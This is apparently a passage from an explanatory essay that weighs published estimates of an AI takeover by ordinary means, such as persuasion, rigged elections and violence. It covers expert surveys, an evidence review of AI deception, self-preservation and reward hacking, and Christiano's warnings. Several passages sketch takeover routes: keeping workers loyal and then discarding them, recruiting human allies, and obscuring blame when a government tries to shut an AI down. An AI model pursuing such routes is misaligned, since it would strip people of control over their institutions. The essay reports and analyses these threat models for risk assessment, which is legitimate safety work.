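Whether the need for human workers would stop a takeover depends heavily on how many the AI needs. Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people. Paying 30 million people $1 million a year each to secure their loyalty would cost $30 trillion a year, roughly the annual output of the American economy. Doing the same for 10,000 people would cost $10 billion a year, which many governments could afford. Cotra thinks that once the number fell to thousands or hundreds, a few people who were coerced or willing to change sides could be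 enough for a takeover.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, treats progress towards self-sufficient AI as a measure of how fast humans are losing their leverage (Clark, in *Import AI 462*). But most people may have very little leverage to begin with. Thirty million workers are less than half a per cent of humanity, and although they would need farmers and doctors to support them, an AI could probably manage without billions of other people.

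Humans would also find it hard to make a bargain last. An AI that needed power-station workers could promise everyone a good life in return for their work, then break the promise once robots could replace them. The workers would do better to demand something that kept them necessary. Another of Lee's readers suggested banning robots with human-level dexterity, so that computers would always need people to maintain them. A second reader would allow repair robots if a person on site controlled them, with each person controlling up to ten. The first replied that inspectors could check a robot's dexterity more easily than whether it was secretly connected to the internet. Either rule would have to apply everywhere, but any country that broke it would have cheaper labour than its neighbours.

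## How likely do researchers think it is?

Published estimates of the danger range from practically zero to about 50% within three years, and a few researchers go higher. Much of that spread reflects disagreement, but some of it arises because people are answering different questions. The large surveys cover extinction, mass death or permanent disempowerment, but none covers how likely an AI would be to succeed by manipulation, rigged elections and violence alone. Mowshowitz's Twitter poll comes closest, but it gives a share of respondents rather than a probability.

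### One forecaster, three numbers

Suppose a forecaster sees a one-in-three chance that somebody builds a superintelligence in the next few years, and a 50% chance that it would then try to take over. If it tried, she gives it an 80% chance of success with any technology it could invent, but only 30% with known technology and methods. She could truthfully put the risk at any of these figures:

- 13% for a takeover of any kind (⅓ × 0.5 × 0.8)
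- 40% for a takeover if a superintelligence exists (0.5 × 0.8)
- 30% for success by ordinary means, if the AI exists and wants power

In this invented example, nobody could work out her 30% from the other two numbers, which is why readers can learn little about the restricted argument from a headline figure.

"Loss of control", the phrase that governments and AI companies prefer, causes more confusion. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Chin, Chiodo and colleagues complain that people who write about it rarely define control, and they define it themselves as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, loss of control is much broader than a takeover, because people could lose control without any AI gaining it, for example if AI systems disrupted the food supply.

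### How good is the evidence?

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues chose 19 studies of AI models and judged how well each one supported its findings, but did not estimate any probabilities. The studies covered eight properties that could help an AI escape control. Three of the researchers scored each study on whether it measured the right thing, whether it measured all of it, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

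| Property | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Agency (making and carrying out plans) | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task) | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong goal in training) | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (copying itself to other computers) | Speculative |
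| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and when it is being tested) | Weakly implausible |

Their overall verdict on loss of control was also "weakly plausible". This means that the evidence points towards the danger but has serious weaknesses, not that the danger is unlikely. Better experiments could change the verdict even if the danger stayed the same. The most serious weakness was a lack of realism, as none of the 19 studies gave good grounds for expecting the same behaviour in ordinary use.

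Researchers may never reach a much firmer verdict on AI's most dangerous properties, because the most convincing experiment would be to let an AI try to take over a real government, and they can't responsibly do that.

The rating for persuasion rests on two studies, a trial of GPT-4 and a test in which models tried to steer people towards bad decisions. Both got middling scores on all three criteria. The researchers stopped looking for studies in August 2025, so they left out the 2026 contest against champion debaters. The evidence that AI can change opinions in conversation is now much better than "weakly plausible" suggests, but the evidence that it could talk an official into betraying a government has not improved.

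The review covers only models available up to mid-2025, and its rating for situational awareness already looks out of date, since Bengio and colleagues found that models can often recognise tests. The two sources differ partly because they define situational awareness differently. Uuk and colleagues worried that a model might only have memorised well-known tests, and they wanted evidence that it knew something about itself. But recognising a test might be enough for a treacherous turn.

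Uuk and colleagues also admit that they favoured influential studies, which tend to have striking results. They left out cases in which people willingly hand decisions over to AI. An AI like Agent-5 would gain much of its power that way, so the review covers only part of the route Kastner described.

### What the international report concluded

More than 100 experts contributed to the second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, and they disagreed about loss of control. Some thought human extinction was a plausible outcome. Others thought catastrophe was implausible, either because AI would never become capable enough or because monitoring would catch the problem in time. Kapoor helped write the report, and its advisers included Narayanan and Geoffrey Hinton, who fears that people won't be able to control a superintelligence.

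Bengio and colleagues set out three conditions for loss of control. An AI must have the necessary abilities, including long-term planning and evading oversight. It must tend to use them against people's wishes, because somebody told it to or because it is misaligned. And people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. An AI that runs a power grid and can spend money has far more opportunity than one that answers customers' questions. The experts disagreed about the overall risk because they disagreed about all three conditions.

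The report concluded that AI systems did not yet pose an immediate risk of loss of control. The systems failed at long tasks, lost track of their progress and couldn't reliably get past the identity checks needed to rent computers. That was a fair summary in February, but by July OpenAI's agents could keep up their attack on Hugging Face for days.

Bengio and colleagues also said the evidence lacks detailed threat modelling, which means working out exactly how an AI would cause the harm. Estimating the likelihood of takeover by ordinary means would require this.

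### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI models with human feedback, and later led AI safety work for the US government. When he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, he wrote that there was a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Gibbs (2026) reported in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*.

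In November he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would "call the shots" and that anyone trying to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the US military. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he called a takeover "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He hoped governments would slow it down, but thought the risk would be exceptionally high even then.

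A few days later, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said the risk of a takeover in the coming year looked more like 10% than 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. These figures are reasonably consistent with a 50% risk over three years. Spread evenly, that would be about 21% a year (1 − 0.5^⅓), and he expects much of the risk to come after the first year.

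One of his reasons was the speed of recent progress. He pointed to hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also thinks the companies' security is so weak that if one of them paused because its model seemed dangerous, somebody could steal the model and carry on. And he doesn't think any single current approach has more than a 50% chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

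The methods he described in Toronto need no new technology. A hostile AI could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to shut it down, it could make it unclear whether the AI, the government or a technology company was to blame. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes him as saying that a person on the street wouldn't be able to tell. This is close to the seventh step of Mowshowitz's plan, surviving discovery.

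Christiano knows the technology well and has little to gain from warning the public about his own industry. But the mathematical results are mainly evidence that AI will soon be very capable, and much weaker evidence about whether it would seek power or could get a general to obey it.

Some researchers at AI companies are just as worried, though their figures are for extinction rather than takeover. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several of these estimates. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the risk at more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about 50%, with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams must be more pessimistic than Christiano, who gives a 50% chance of takeover alone and thinks people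 might survive it.

### What do larger groups think?

A typical AI researcher gives a much lower number. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 of them estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% on a similar question among the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. People who attend such events are probably more worried to begin with.

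Another question in the 2023 survey asked respondents to assume that AI would outperform people at every task. On that assumption, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their median estimates of the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's people within five years:

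| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or beats the best humans at everything) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures cover only deaths, so they would not include a bloodless takeover through a front man. The survey also closed a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

Another of the panel's forecasts is more relevant to a political takeover. The median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress was rapid, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. The experts had human rulers in mind, but an AI acting through a human front man would have the same reason to disempower courts and legislatures.

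For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed 24 risks and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, between 2025 and 2030. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be at least 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave no more than a 25% chance by 2031, even though they used a lower death threshold, counting any AI-driven event that killed 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The two panels' estimates are consistent only if the 18 risks overlap almost completely.

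Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers' median date for AI that could do nearly everything people do moved by more than 69 years depending on how the question described that AI. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people how likely human extinction was by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered in percentages, and about 750,000 times lower when they gave odds in the form "1 in X".

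Experts have also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of them gave AI only a 30% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. An AI-assisted proof of one, the Riemann hypothesis, came in November 2026. In spring 2026 the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel didn't expect a model to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time until about 2030, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. By December models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though perhaps not 80% of the time. Surveys from even a year ago therefore probably understate the chance that superintelligence will arrive soon, though they may still be right about what it would do.

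More than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). They could want this without expecting a takeover, because a 5% chance of losing control of the world would be reason enough.

### The chance of a human dictator

The AI Futures Project puts the chance of a company head becoming dictator at 2% to 20%, assuming no AI takes over first. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is 40% likely would multiply that range by 0.6, giving an overall chance of 1.2% to 12%. The group thinks the figure would be higher if it included small groups of plotters. It would be lower if several companies stayed level with each other, or if a government-led slowdown placed officials inside the companies to monitor them.

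This is probably the closest published figure to an estimate for the political methods, since Kastner's CEO rises mainly through politics. But it also depends on how likely it is that a CEO wants to be dictator and that developers learn to control their AIs, and it isn't limited to takeovers that follow Mowshowitz's rules.

### Which part does each side dispute?

To take over the world this way, an AI would have to be capable enough, seek power, be free to act, not be stopped by an equally powerful rival, and succeed using only manipulation, rigged elections and violence. Sceptics differ over which of these conditions they think would not be met.

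| Factor | Who doubts it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Capable enough | Yann LeCun, Kapoor and Narayanan | Language models lack something essential, or extra computing power stops helping at most real tasks |
| Wants power | Pinker, LeCun | Natural selection gave humans a drive to dominate, and intelligence alone doesn't |
| Free to act | Sceptics who trust monitoring | Developers would notice and stop it |
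| No equal stops it | Nearly half of Mowshowitz's voters, Barak and Edelman | Other AIs, or people using them, would fight back |
| Ordinary means are enough | Hanania, Mercier, Lee | Politics is too unpredictable, people are hard to fool, and workers would talk |

LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is one of the best-known sceptics. In 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that the idea of AI soon threatening humanity was "complete B.S." His doubts about what AI can do are harder to defend after the mathematical results of 2026, although proving a theorem is very different from running a political campaign. His doubts about whether AI would have a motive to take over are largely unaffected. The summer's break-ins weakened those doubts much less than they weakened the case for trusting monitoring.

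Rejecting one factor is enough to make someone a sceptic. If two people gave every factor an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, both would put the overall probability at 33%. If one of them lowered "wants power" to 2%, that person's overall probability would fall to 0.8%, even though the two would still agree about persuasion, elections and coups.

Arguments for the danger often assume at the start that an AI could take over. Uuk and colleagues summarise one by the philosopher Leonard Dung, which begins with the premise that people could build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100, without explaining how the AI would do it. Dung then argues that somebody will build such AI, that some of it will be misaligned, and that misaligned AI will try to take over.

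This may be why estimates for ordinary means are so scarce. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to invent whatever it needs, so he has little reason to ask how it would take over without new technology. LeCun doubts that anyone will build one from language models, so the question doesn't arise for him. Most people who have examined the methods closely, such as Singh on coups and Kalla and Broockman on campaigns, were studying humans and had no reason to estimate what an AI could do.
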